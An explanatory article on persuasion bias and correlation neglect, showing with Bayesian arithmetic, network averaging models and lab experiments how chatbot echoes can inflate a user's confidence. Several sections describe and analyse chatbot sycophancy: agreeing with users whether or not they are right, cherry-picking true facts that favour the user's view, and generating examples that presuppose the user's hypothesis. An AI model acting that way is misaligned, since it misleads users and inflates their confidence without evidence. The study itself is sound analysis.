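# Persuasion bias and echoed claims: how chatbots can inflate a user's confidence

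## What does it mean to count an echoed claim twice?

Persuasion bias is the failure to account for repetition in information. A person with this bias who hears a message twice treats the second hearing as further evidence and grows more confident without having learned anything new. *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) presents a formal model of how the bias shapes opinion in a social network.

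The same problem arises with chatbots. When a user types a claim and the chatbot restates it in different words, the reply looks like the view of a second party. Such a reply is an echo, meaning that its content depends on the user's own claim and not on new evidence about the world. If the user becomes more confident after an echo without gaining any evidence, the result is confidence inflation. Probability theory provides a standard for how much her confidence should change, which is needed to measure the inflation.

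### How far evidence should move a belief

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a claim with a 75% chance of being true has odds of 3 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs, takes a simple form in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) explains that evidence is relevant only if it helps distinguish a true claim from a false one.

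Suppose a driver hears a hum from her car and thinks it equally likely that a wheel bearing has worn out or that something else is wrong. Her odds are 1 to 1. She then notices that the hum changes when she turns. Say that this happens three times as often with worn bearings as with other faults. Multiplying her odds by this ratio of 3 gives 3 to 1, so her confidence that a bearing is worn should be 75%.

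She may multiply again for a second piece of evidence if the two pieces are independent given the truth. This means that once we know whether the bearing is worn, learning one piece gives us no further information about the other. Two competent mechanics who inspect the car separately will tend to agree because both are looking at the same bearing, and she can still count both reports. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) makes this point in a footnote in *Experts* and credits it to Richard Jeffrey. Multiplying again is a mistake when the reports are also linked in some other way, for instance because the second mechanic copied the first one's report.

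Now the driver tells a chatbot that the hum changes in turns and that she suspects the bearing. The chatbot replies that a hum that changes in turns does suggest a worn bearing. She treats this reply as new evidence, as strong as her own, and multiplies by 3 again.

| Echoes she counts as evidence | Odds she computes | Her confidence | Right confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 75% |
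| 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 75% |
| 2 | 27 to 1 | 96.4% | 75% |
| 3 | 81 to 1 | 98.8% | 75% |
| 4 | 243 to 1 | 99.6% | 75% |

Her arithmetic is correct in every row, but she assigns the reply a ratio of 3 when it should be 1. The same kind of error can inflate her confidence even when her initial evidence is weak. A hunch with a ratio of 1.2 justifies about 55% confidence, and ten echoes, each counted at 1.2, raise it to 88%.

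She loses calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. Of the many claims a well-calibrated person holds with 80% confidence, about 80% are true. If a thousand drivers were in her position, each with a single piece of evidence of ratio 3, about 750 would be right about their cars. After counting four echoes each, all thousand would be 99.6% confident, including the 250 who are wrong.

### Why a chatbot would echo

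The usual explanation is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with what the user says, whether or not it is true. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) traces it to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its replies. People often give good ratings to replies that agree with them, so the training favours agreement.

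Researchers define sycophancy differently. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) call a model sycophantic if it supports the user's understanding of a task whether or not that understanding is correct. They distinguish a validating manner from agreement with a user's mistakes, since a chatbot can be effusive and still correct the user. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) uses a much narrower test for what it calls factual sycophancy, in which the assistant must first correct a false claim and then give way when the user pushes back. This test misses a chatbot that agrees from the first message, even though that is the clearest case of echoing. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) prefers the term "complacent" but describes the behaviour in familiar terms, as models approving and reinforcing users' beliefs even when those beliefs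 are false or potentially harmful.

The broad definition suits this question best, but sycophancy, which is a tendency of the chatbot, is still distinct from an echo, which is a particular reply. Even a chatbot that isn't sycophantic produces an echo when a user asks it to summarize her own argument. If she reads the summary an hour later and feels more convinced because of it, she has counted her own argument twice.

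### Four kinds of echo

The simplest kind of echo is restatement, in which the chatbot repeats the user's claim, perhaps better organised and more confidently than she put it. She wrongly assumes that the claim now comes from a source other than herself. If she had suspected a tyre instead of a bearing, the chatbot would have written an equally tidy paragraph about tyres, so its paragraph about bearings has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives her no reason to be more confident.

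A chatbot may also endorse a claim by saying that it is right, rather than only repeating it. The user's mistake is then to assume that the endorsement depends on the facts. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot whether films are getting longer. The chatbot is likely to say yes, but it is also likely to say yes if the user asks whether films are getting shorter. If it would have agreed either way, its answer is not evidence about the length of films.

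Goldman's paper contains a proof of why such a yes is worthless, though he was writing about human experts and their followers. Let X be the first person's belief in a claim H, and Y the second person's belief in it. The likelihood ratio for the two beliefs together splits into two factors:

[P(X | H) / P(X | not-H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not-H)]

The first factor measures how strongly X's belief alone supports H, and the second measures what Y's agreement adds. If X is a guru and Y is a blind follower who believes whatever X believes, both probabilities in the second factor are 1, so the factor is 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. The same is true if Y agrees with X only 80% of the time but at the same rate whether H is true or false, because 0.8 divided by 0.8 is also 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector" of X, and a second or a hundredth reflector adds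 nothing either. A chatbot that endorses a user's claims is a non-discriminating reflector of the user, even if it sometimes disagrees, as long as it is equally likely to disagree whether the claim is true or false.

Restatement and endorsement add nothing. The other two kinds of echo are harder to recognize because the reply does contain something the user didn't already have.

One of these consists of examples that take the claim for granted. Batista and Griffiths describe a user who shares a hypothesis with a chatbot, which then generates data as if the hypothesis were true. The user treats the data as an independent sample from the world and updates on them, which Batista and Griffiths rightly call circular. Their experiment uses a number puzzle in which a player sees the sequence 2-4-6 and has to guess the rule behind it. The true rule is that all three numbers are even, but the player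 guesses that they go up by two, and the chatbot offers 8-10-12. This sequence does obey the true rule, and it would refute a player who had guessed "numbers below seven". But it can't distinguish "even numbers" from "up by two", because the chatbot chose it to fit the guess and would have offered it under either rule. A player who thinks the sequence was drawn at random from everything the rule allows will see it as strong confirmation, because few even triples rise in steps of two.

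In the last kind of echo, the chatbot selects true facts that favour the user's claim. Chandra and colleagues imagine a user who says she has doubts about the flu shot on a day with two relevant headlines. One reports a study that found no link between vaccines and autism, and the other reports a child's severe allergic reaction to the shot. An impartial chatbot would pick one at random. A chatbot that says only true things, but picks those that best support the user's view, will mention the allergic reaction, and the user's mistake is to treat that fact as if it had been picked impartially. Chandra and colleagues call this chatbot a factual sycophant. The term is distinct from "factual sycophancy" in the narrower test above, where the assistant ends up accepting a falsehood.

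The numbers in Chandra and colleagues' simulations can be used to calculate the size of that mistake. Each fact supports a claim with probability 3/5 if the claim is true and 2/5 if it is false. A supporting fact picked at random therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and the unsuspecting user gives the chatbot's fact the same value. But a chatbot that looks through two facts for a supporting one will find it 84% of the time if the claim is true and 64% of the time if it is false, so the proper ratio is 84/64, or about 1.31. With ten facts to look through, the chatbot almost always finds support whether or not the claim is true, and the ratio falls to about 1.006. A selected fact is therefore weaker evidence the more facts the chatbot had to choose from, and almost no evidence if it had the whole internet.

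### When agreement is evidence

A second opinion can still be useful. Goldman's second factor exceeds 1 whenever the second party is more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false, which requires that the second party could have disagreed had the claim been false.

Goldman describes two ways of meeting the condition. The second party may reach the belief without relying on the first at all, as a separate eyewitness does, or a laboratory that runs its own experiment. Or the second party may hear the first party's argument, look for objections that the first had missed, and agree only after finding answers to them. A chatbot could in principle do either. It could consult repair records that the driver has never seen, or it could test her reasoning and tell her when a hum that changes in turns suggests a different fault.

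Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general, and that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. Some cases do raise doubts about the principle. If a follower chose her guru after carefully comparing several gurus' track records, her choice is some evidence that he is reliable, even if she now repeats him word for word. But it is hard to see how this could make a chatbot's echo count as evidence for the user's claim, since the chatbot did not choose its user and echoes whoever is typing.

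Dependence comes in degrees, so "ignore anything that isn't independent" is a bad rule too. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculate how much evidence three reports from one source provide when each is correct 65% of the time. If the three agree, they provide as much evidence as three independent reports when their errors are uncorrelated, about 1.7 when the correlation is 0.3, about 1.3 when it is 0.6, and exactly one when they are copies. Counting the source once is therefore right for copies but discards real evidence in the other cases. Weatherson (2021), in *Mixing Expert Opinion*, uses a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, that how a person should respond to two experts depends on what she already believes about how the experts are related.

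That relation is difficult for a chatbot user to judge, since "you're right" reads the same whether the chatbot checked the claim or agreed automatically. Suppose the driver is 75% confident and the chatbot checks her claim independently, agreeing 90% of the time when she is right and 30% of the time when she is wrong. That ratio of 3 means its agreement should raise her confidence to 90%, which was a mistake when the reply was an echo. If the chatbot checks only half the time and otherwise just agrees, it will say yes in 95% of the cases where she is right and 65% of those where she is wrong. The ratio drops to about 1.46, and a yes should raise her confidence only to 81%. A no should lower it to 30% with either chatbot, because disagreement can only come from a check.

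## What does the economics of persuasion bias show?

Repetition is harder to spot in a group than in a chat with one other party, because a message can come back through other people. DeMarzo and colleagues worked out what happens to a group's opinions when its members keep averaging what they hear without allowing for repetition. They mainly wanted to know who ends up with the most influence over the group, but the same framework can be applied to just two parties, a user and a chatbot.

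### How the model works

Suppose the driver wants to know what replacing the bearing will cost, and her friends Ben and Cleo are guessing too. *Robust Opinion Aggregation and its Dynamics* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Corrao and Lanzani, 2019) describes the model's ingredients. Each person starts with a signal, which is the true value plus an independent, normally distributed random error. Some people's signals are more precise than others', where precision is one divided by the variance of the error. When independent signals are combined, their precisions add up. A network records who listens to whom. Each person also assigns a precision to everyone she listens to, and she may be wrong.

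In the first round, each person averages her own signal with those she hears and gives more weight to the ones she thinks more precise. The weight that person i puts on person j is

T_ij = precision i assigns to j ÷ total precision i assigns to everyone she listens to, herself included

If the assigned precisions are correct, this is the best estimate she can make, because the signals are new to her and independent. The mistake comes in the second round. By then, what people say is already a mixture of signals, and the listener has heard some of them before or supplied them herself. She averages anyway, with the same weights, and does so again in every later round:

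x(t+1) = T x(t)

Here x(t) is the list of everyone's estimates after t rounds, and T is the table of weights. The rule predates the paper and is named after the statistician Morris DeGroot. DeMarzo and colleagues gave it a theoretical basis by deriving the weights from an estimation problem and treating the reuse of those weights as persuasion bias.

Suppose the friends' signals are equally precise and everyone knows it. The driver listens to Ben and Cleo, and they both listen to her, but Ben and Cleo never talk to each other. The three friends' first guesses are $410, $340 and $270.

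| Round | Driver | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $410 | $340 | $270 |
| 1 | $340 | $375 | $340 |
| 2 | $352 | $358 | $340 |
| 3 | $350 | $355 | $346 |
| Limit | $350 | $350 | $350 |

After one round, the driver's estimate is $340, the average of the three signals and the best estimate they allow, since all three are equally good. She then abandons it because Ben tells her $375 and she treats this as new information, even though half of it comes from her own $410.

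### Why position counts as well as accuracy

We can calculate the $350 without running the rounds. We find weights w, one for each person and adding up to 1, such that w = wT. Averaging the group's estimates with these weights gives the same answer after every round, because w x(t+1) = wT x(t) = w x(t). So if everyone ends up at a common figure, it must be w x(0), the weighted average of the original signals.

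Everyone ends up at a common figure if two fairly mild conditions hold, which Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, credit to the economists Golub and Jackson (2010). A chain of listening must lead from each person to every other, and opinions must not cycle forever. When such chains connect everyone, opinions won't cycle if at least one person keeps some weight on her own view.

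For the three friends the weights are 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7. The driver's guess makes up 43% of the final answer, although it is no more accurate than the others and should count for a third. DeMarzo and colleagues call this effect social influence, meaning that a person's sway over the group depends on how well connected she is as well as on how accurate she is. Under the equation w = wT, her influence is the sum of each listener's own influence times the weight that listener gives her. One influential listener can therefore add more to her influence than several whom nobody listens to.

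When listening is mutual and people agree about precisions, each person's influence is proportional to her own precision multiplied by the total precision of everyone she listens to, herself included. The first factor reflects her accuracy and the second her position in the network. Suppose the driver's guess had only half the precision of each friend's guess, and all three knew it. Her guess should get 20% of the weight but would get 29%. Her friends would discount it correctly in every round, but it would still count for too much because they would hear it again each time she reported an average that contained it.

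DeMarzo and colleagues also use the model to predict what they call unidimensional opinions. When people hold views on many issues, their differences come to fall along a single "left-right" line before they disappear. This happens because disagreements fade at different speeds, and the slowest to fade is the last one left on every issue. Among the three friends, that is the disagreement between Ben and Cleo, who never talk to each other, and the driver's views fall between theirs.

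### Why correcting for repetition is hard

To avoid her mistake in the second round, the driver would have had to remember telling Ben $410 and know that he averaged her guess with his own and listened to no one else. She could then have worked out that his own guess was $340, noticed that she had already used it, and ignored him. This is manageable with three people. With thirty who all talk to each other, she would need to know every route by which her own guess could have come back to her.

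Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues say that economists often leave Bayes' rule aside when they model groups partly because real people can hardly assess how much information another person's opinion contains. They add that DeMarzo and colleagues defend reusing old weights as a rule of thumb for people with limited reasoning ability, while accepting that it is bad statistics. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel described the habit differently in an earlier paper, *A Model of Persuasion* (2000), in which people act as though those they listen to were a representative sample of everyone with valuable information.

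This defence only partly applies to chatbots. Information passes directly between a user and a chatbot, and the user can scroll up to see what she typed. If complicated networks were the only reason people double-count, chatbot users should be nearly immune. But a chatbot's reply mixes what the user supplied with what the chatbot learned in training, and its wording doesn't separate the two. The economic model also can't settle whether people double-count even when the repetition is in plain view, so that question needs experiments.

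### Where opinions settle and how certain people feel

Persuasion bias can pull a group's estimate away from the best one available, and it can make people too sure of whatever estimate they hold. Discussions of the model often fail to distinguish these effects. The equation x(t+1) = T x(t) describes only the first, because it tracks estimates and has no term for certainty.

Counting the same information repeatedly can inflate confidence far more than it harms the estimate. For the three friends, the typical error of the final answer (its standard error, the square root of the variance) is only about 2% larger than that of the plain average. But if each friend also keeps a running total of precision and adds whatever precision the others claim, as if every report were new, the totals grow quickly. If each signal has a precision of 1, the driver's total is 3 after one round, 7 after two and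 17 after three. The correct total can't exceed 3, because the whole group has only three signals.

When the group is just a user and a chatbot, echoes can raise the user's certainty without changing her opinion at all. The following example applies the averaging rule and adds an assumption about perceived precision. The driver guesses $410, and the chatbot, which has no evidence of its own, tells her that $410 sounds right. Any weighted average of $410 and $410 is $410, so her opinion doesn't change. But she becomes more certain if she counts each echo as a new signal as good as her own. If we measure in units of her guess's standard error, her guess has a precision of 1. After k echoes, she perceives a precision of 1 + k and a standard error of 1/√(1 + k).

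| Echoes counted | Perceived precision | Perceived standard error | True standard error | How often her "95%" range contains the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 95% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.71 | 1 | 83% |
| 3 | 4 | 0.50 | 1 | 67% |
| 9 | 10 | 0.32 | 1 | 46% |
| 99 | 100 | 0.10 | 1 | 16% |

Nine echoes shrink the driver's perceived standard error from 1 to 0.32, while the true error stays at 1. The range that she thinks is 95% likely to contain the right price now misses it more often than not. Her estimate hasn't changed, so a measure based only on estimates would not detect her inflated confidence. Acemoglu and colleagues use such a measure, the "learning gap", which is the distance between a group's final opinion and the average of all its members' signals. The gap is zero for the driver and her echo, even though she is overconfident.

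The echoes distort her estimate once she gets real evidence. Suppose a mechanic quotes $310, and his quote is as precise as her original guess. She should move halfway, from $410 to $360. But after nine echoes she thinks her own figure is ten times as precise as his, so she gives his quote a weight of 1/11 and moves only to about $401.

This is consistent with the last section, where echoes pushed the driver's confidence in a worn bearing from 75% to above 99%. When the question is whether something is true, a person's opinion and her certainty are the same number, so inflating one inflates the other. They are separate numbers only when she is estimating a quantity.

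### When naive averaging still finds the truth

A group can still reach an accurate estimate despite persuasion bias. Golub and Jackson (2010) asked when people who naively average one another's opinions will arrive at the truth as the group grows. *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds in an endogenous opinion dynamics* (2013) restates their condition that nobody may be excessively influential, meaning each person's influence must shrink to zero as the group grows.

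If every signal has an error variance of 1, the variance of the final opinion is the sum of the squared influence weights. When all the weights are tiny, so is that sum, and the individual errors cancel out. This holds even when the weights are unequal and people hear the same things repeatedly.

The condition fails if one person stays central as the group grows. Suppose that in a town of a thousand people, everyone listens to herself and to one broadcaster, and the broadcaster listens to everyone. His influence on the town's final opinion is about a third, however large the town gets. That opinion has a standard error of about 0.33, ten times that of a plain average of the thousand signals.

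Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues found that a large society's ability to reach the truth is fragile even without a broadcaster. They studied a wider family of updating rules, in which people may, for example, distrust extreme opinions. They showed that for every rule that leads a large society to the truth, the family contains another rule, arbitrarily close to it, that does not.

The result is little reassurance for a lone chatbot user anyway. Naive averaging works in a large society because each new member brings a new signal, whereas prolonging a conversation with a chatbot that echoes the user adds no information. The condition also concerns only where opinions settle, not how confident people are, so a society may settle on the truth and still be far too sure of it.

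### When an AI does the averaging

A chatbot that millions of people consult looks much like the broadcaster, except that its output draws on its users' opinions. Acemoglu and colleagues add an AI of this kind to the averaging model. In each round, everyone mixes the AI's output into their own opinion, and the AI then mixes a weighted average of everyone's current opinions into its output.

The model divides society into a majority and a minority, each of whose members talk mostly to their own side. Even without the AI, this gives the majority too much influence. If the majority is three times the size of the minority, and people are ten times as likely to connect with their own side as with the other, the majority gets 88% of the final weight instead of the 75% it deserves based on its size. An AI that gave less weight to the majority's opinions could in principle correct this.

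An AI aggregator can reliably improve learning only if it updates slowly enough. Below a certain speed, some range of training weights improves learning across all the levels of segregation and reliance on AI that Acemoglu and colleagues consider, but above it no range does. A fast aggregator feeds back distortions in opinions it has just shaped, while a slow one draws on a longer history, so the distortions return more weakly. Giving the minority more weight in training helps only when segregation is moderate. With little segregation the correction overshoots, and with a lot of it the two groups talk too little to counter the aggregator's influence.

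This test is demanding because the same weights have to help in every one of those environments. An aggregator could fail it and still improve learning in the society that uses it. But the result shows that a model can add to distortion without taking sides, by returning people's opinions to them too quickly. The result describes where opinions settle and doesn't address how certain people feel.

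### What a persuader can do with repetition

Unlike the models above, *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, by Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, includes someone who is trying to mislead others. A media owner controls several outlets, and readers suffer from correlation neglect, the wider error of treating sources as independent when they share evidence. The readers know exactly how reliable each outlet is on its own, but the owner can still manipulate them by choosing which outlets carry good or bad news at the same time. The best strategy is to bunch the bad news together and spread the good news out.

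For example, suppose three outlets report on whether a project is sound, and each is right 60% of the time. A reader who initially thinks the project is 50% likely to be sound backs it if at least two reports are favourable. If the project is unsound and the outlets err independently, this happens 35% of the time. Now suppose the owner coordinates the outlets so that, when the project is unsound, either exactly two reports are favourable or none is. Each outlet is still right 60% of the time, but the reader now backs the unsound project 60% of the time, because favourable reports appear only in the pairs needed to persuade the reader.

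More outlets give the owner more power. With 1,001 outlets that are each right only 51% of the time, the same trick wins the reader over to an unsound project 98% of the time. Denter, Dumav and Ginzburg (2019), in *Social Connectivity, Media Bias, and Correlation Neglect*, report a similar general result from related work by Levy and her co-authors. As the number of signals grows, a persuader who can design them gets close to his best possible outcome.

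Denter and colleagues study a case in which the persuader has less control. A biased newspaper sends one report to all voters, who also have their own independent information and share what they know with friends. A voter who hears the report through several friends counts it several times. Suppose the newspaper always praises a competent government and praises an incompetent one half the time. Its praise then has a likelihood ratio of 2, but a voter who receives it directly and through five friends treats it as six independent reports, with a combined ratio of 2 to the sixth power, or 64.

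A voter's friends also pass on their own information, which works against the newspaper. On balance, more connections lead the newspaper to report more honestly if voters already lean towards the government, and less honestly if they lean against it. Even with unlimited connections, the newspaper still lies some of the time and a bad government sometimes wins, so independent evidence weakens the effect of repetition but does not remove it.

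These results set an upper limit on the harm that correlation neglect allows. They don't predict what a chatbot will do, because a sycophantic chatbot has no outcome of its own to promote and pushes each user towards whatever she already thinks. But with chatbots too, checking the reliability of each source separately gives no protection if the sources are connected. A user may know how often a chatbot is right in general and still misjudge how strongly its agreement supports her view.

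### When a language model returns a population's beliefs

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, do track certainty. They model a language model and its users, all trying to estimate the same quantity. Unlike in DeMarzo and colleagues' model, each user makes a new measurement in every round. She combines her measurements with what the AI tells her, and the AI learns from all the users' beliefs. The users treat the AI as an independent source, so each counts her own beliefs again when the AI repeats them, and the AI then learns from the resulting overconfident beliefs.

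The outcome depends on trust. Let λ₁ be the fraction of a user's stated precision that the AI accepts, and λ₂ the fraction of the AI's stated precision that a user accepts. (In this model λ measures trust between the two sides.) With N − 1 users and one AI, precision that goes from the users to the AI and back comes home multiplied by

R = (N − 1) λ₁ λ₂

If R is greater than 1, the recycled precision grows exponentially, while the real evidence grows by only a steady amount each round. New measurements soon have almost no effect, and the group stays stuck with its early errors. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then almost surely never reaches the truth, no matter how many measurements its members make, but that it almost surely does if R is 1 or less.

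In numerical simulations by Qiu and colleagues, groups with R = 0.9 converged on the true value, and every group with R = 1.1 settled on a false one. When R was exactly 1, the groups still moved towards the truth but were overconfident. With a hundred users, R exceeds 1 as soon as each side accepts more than a tenth of the other's stated precision. They call this a weak condition, though they add that people tend to trust a source less as the group behind it grows. They also acknowledge that fact-checking and anything the AI learns independently of humans work against settling on a false value.

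For a single user, R is λ₁ × λ₂. It can exceed 1 only if the user or the chatbot treats the other as more certain than the other claims to be, so lock-in to a false belief looks unlikely. But the user's confidence can be inflated even when R is below 1. If the chatbot has no measurements of its own, the equations imply that in the long run the user perceives 1/(1 − R) times the precision she really has. A user who discounts the chatbot's echo of her own certainty by half ends up claiming twice her real precision. If she discounts it by only a tenth, she claims ten times her real precision. In both cases her estimate still approaches the truth.

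Qiu and colleagues' evidence beyond the mathematics is weaker. In one simulation, a small language model played a hundred agents who repeatedly consulted an "authority". The same model played the authority, which could see the agents' opinions. The topics came from a Reddit debating forum. Opinions on how history will judge the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg began in two camps and were tightly clustered after 200 rounds. This shows that the loop can run in ordinary language as well as in numbers. But the agents' instructions specified how far to trust the authority, so the simulation leaves open the central question of how far people trust a chatbot.

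Qiu and colleagues also looked at WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. They found sudden and lasting drops in the diversity of ideas in users' messages after new GPT versions were released, as the hypothesis predicts, although in some cases diversity rose over time. A new version can also attract different users or lead people to try different tasks, which could change the mix of messages without any feedback loop. The diversity of ideas in users' messages also doesn't measure how confident users are in those ideas.

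## Do people really treat repeated information as independent?

Many people count repeated information as new evidence, even when they know exactly where the repetition comes from and earn more for accurate answers. Others correct for the repetition without help, and a short hint can remove most of the bias. This evidence comes from experiments without AI, so it concerns how people handle repetition in general.

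### Overlapping signals from a known source

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) asked participants, mostly University of Bonn students, to estimate how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent and equally reliable signal of the number. One group saw all four signals. The other saw A's signal and the reports of three automated intermediaries, each of which averaged A's signal with that of one other computer.

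In one task the container held 10 items, and the signals were 12, 9, 10 and 0. The first group saw those numbers, while the second saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Both sets contain the same information, because anyone who knows that A's signal was 12 can recover the 9 behind the first intermediary's report by doubling 10.5 and subtracting 12. The best estimate for both groups is therefore 7.75, the average of the four signals. A participant in the second group who averages the four reports gets 9.88, because she gives A's signal 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%. The median answers were 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second.

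Enke and Zimmermann measure the mistake with a number χ, which they call naïveté:

estimate = average of all four signals + 3/8 × χ × (A's signal − average of the other three)

A participant with χ = 0 corrects fully for the overlap, and one with χ = 1 averages the reports as if they were independent. With 47 people in each group, the median χ was 0.68 for those who saw overlapping reports and 0.05 for those who saw the raw signals. After Enke and Zimmermann added two more groups who played for higher stakes, the answers to nine of the ten tasks differed significantly in the direction expected from double-counting. In the original groups, the mistake cost participants about €2.70 each, almost half of what the average person earned for accuracy.

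Misunderstood instructions probably don't explain the double-counting, because participants had to calculate the intermediaries' reports from sample signals before they could start. They also corrected well for simpler distortions. When each intermediary reported a single computer's signal multiplied by 1.5, nearly everyone undid the multiplication. In another version, machines added a known constant to the overlapping reports, and participants typically subtracted the constant but still double-counted A's signal.

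The size of the bias is less certain than its existence. In an online appendix, Enke and Zimmermann report a median χ of only 0.24 for a version of the same task in which 46 participants could start whenever they felt ready. The median was 0.39 in a version in which, among other changes, people were told in advance what range of numbers to expect.

### Who makes the mistake

Individual values of χ cluster near 0 and near 1, so few people are close to the median of 0.68. Enke and Zimmermann fitted a statistical model that sorts the 94 participants who saw overlapping reports into two types. The first type, 17% of them, answered almost exactly right. The other 83% had an average χ of 0.79, although their answers varied widely. People with better school grades and higher scores on a reasoning test were less biased.

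Laziness doesn't seem to be the cause. When Enke and Zimmermann tripled the rewards, participants spent longer on each task, but their median χ was still 0.65. They also didn't improve over the ten tasks, though they received no feedback to learn from.

In a separate experiment that did provide feedback, 288 people traded assets whose hidden values they had to estimate. In the markets where everyone saw overlapping reports, prices tended to be too high when A's signal was above the others and too low when it was below them. This bias did not shrink even though traders learned the true value after every round.

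The main experiment asked participants only for a best estimate, so it shows that double-counting moves estimates but not whether it makes people more certain. These markets offer an indirect clue about that. The more naive traders held more of the overpriced assets and made less money, so they evidently trusted their estimates enough to act on them. If they had doubted their estimates, they could have traded cautiously and left more accurate traders to set the price.

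### What makes the mistake disappear

Enke and Zimmermann then varied the task to find out why people fail to correct for overlap.

| Version with overlapping reports | Participants | Median χ |
|---|---|---|
| Original: four computers, three intermediaries | 47 | 0.68 |
| Two computers, one intermediary | 47 | 0.00 |
| Two computers, three intermediaries | 47 | 0.25 |
| Original, alternating with raw signals | 47 | 0.02 |
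| Original, with a hint to think about the intermediaries | 46 | 0.09 |
| Original, with advice to recover the signals | 47 | 0.00 |

The bias vanished with two computers and one intermediary. Enke and Zimmermann then added two more intermediaries. The arithmetic was no harder, because the right answer was still the average of A's and B's signals and one intermediary still reported it. But average χ rose by 0.34, apparently because the extra reports made the overlap harder to notice or think through.

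The hint's effect supports this explanation, since most participants could do the arithmetic once they saw that it was needed. Average χ fell by 0.37 when participants got a hint to think carefully about what the intermediaries did and what this meant for their estimates, even though the hint didn't include instructions for correcting anything. Alternating between overlapping and raw signals also worked, presumably because it drew attention to the difference between them.

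It is hard to conclude from the version with one intermediary that chatbot users are safe from double-counting, even though a chat also involves only two parties. The intermediary's report was itself the right answer, so participants could copy it without noticing any overlap. The version with three intermediaries is closer to an echo. One of them passed on A's signal unchanged, so the same number appeared on the screen twice, and people gave A's signal too much weight. Participants in both versions also had a diagram showing how each report was produced, which chatbot users don't have.

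### Persuasion bias in human networks

Enke and Zimmermann used automated intermediaries so that participants wouldn't have to guess how other people reason. *An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks* (Brandts, Giritligil and Weber, 2015) instead let people pass information to one another and tested the exact weights that DeMarzo and colleagues' model predicts. In groups of four, each person received a private signal of a hidden number. Over 16 rounds, they entered their guesses and saw the guesses of the people they listened to. They could see a map of the network throughout, and they earned more the closer their guesses were to the number.

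The first experiment had 144 participants. In 20 groups, everyone sat in a circle and heard from two neighbours. Persuasion bias doesn't harm the final estimate in such a network, because it gives each signal 25% of the weight, as perfect reasoning would. The groups came close to equal weights, which is consistent with both persuasion bias and perfect reasoning.

The other 16 groups used a lopsided network, in which perfect reasoning and persuasion bias would lead to different results. Everyone heard person 1, person 1 heard only person 4, and person 3 heard everyone. Perfect reasoning would still give each person's signal a weight of 25%, but persuasion bias would give person 1's signal 38% and person 2's only 7%.

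This network also distinguishes persuasion bias from a rival rule, proposed in *Influential Listeners* (Corazzini, Pavesi and colleagues, 2012), that people give extra weight to those who listen to many others. This makes some sense, because a person who hears everyone has more information. In the lopsided network, person 3 can average all four signals after one round, and the others would do well to copy her then.

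The table gives the percentage of the final estimate that comes from each person's signal. The rival rule has an adjustable strength, set here to the value that best fits the data in *Influential Listeners*.

| Network | Source of the weights | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brandts and colleagues' | Persuasion bias predicts | 38 | 7 | 19 | 36 |
| | Rival rule predicts | 21 | 13 | 33 | 33 |
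| | Brandts and colleagues found | 36 | 7 | 22 | 34 |
| *Influential Listeners* | Persuasion bias predicts | 42 | 10 | 16 | 32 |
| | *Influential Listeners* found | 27 | 20 | 22 | 31 |
| | Brandts and colleagues found | 46 | 3 | 21 | 29 |

In their own network, Brandts and colleagues could reject equal weights but not the weights predicted by persuasion bias. They then tested the network from *Influential Listeners* with 76 new participants, and persuasion bias again predicted the weights better than the rival rule.

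The two studies conflict, and the shape of the network can't be the reason, because they obtained different weights from the same network. But they disagree mainly about the size and form of the bias. Both rejected equal weights in the lopsided network, so both found that a person's position affected her influence. Persuasion bias predicts that the weights' distances from the correct 25% will add up to 48 percentage points. Brandts and colleagues found a total of 51, and *Influential Listeners* found 16, about two-thirds less than predicted.

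Brandts and colleagues suggest that their own task may have been more demanding and its rewards less closely tied to good reasoning, so participants fell back on a simple rule. Enke and Zimmermann's results support the explanation about difficulty better than the one about rewards, since a more complicated structure increased double-counting but higher pay didn't reduce it.

The network experiments also identify the cause of the error less precisely. A participant who ignores a neighbour's revised guess may be allowing for repetition, or she may distrust the neighbour's reasoning. The estimated weights combine the choices of all four members, so they can't show which members double-counted. Enke and Zimmermann's design avoids this problem but leaves out the repeated exchanges that the economic model describes.

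### Many reports of one source

Outside the laboratory, people read several articles that make the same claim and must decide how much weight to give the agreement. They rarely receive numbers that they can separate with arithmetic. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) studied this decision with invented news articles about Japan's economy. Four articles predicted that the economy would keep improving, and one predicted that it wouldn't.

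Some of the 240 participants read four favourable articles that each cited a different expert. Others read four that all cited the same expert. A third group read one article on each side. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed that the economy would keep improving.

Citing four experts raised the average rating by 15 points over the group with one article on each side, and citing one expert four times raised it by 13. Most participants had noticed the repetition, since they could pick out the cited experts from a list. The result held even among those who identified every source correctly.

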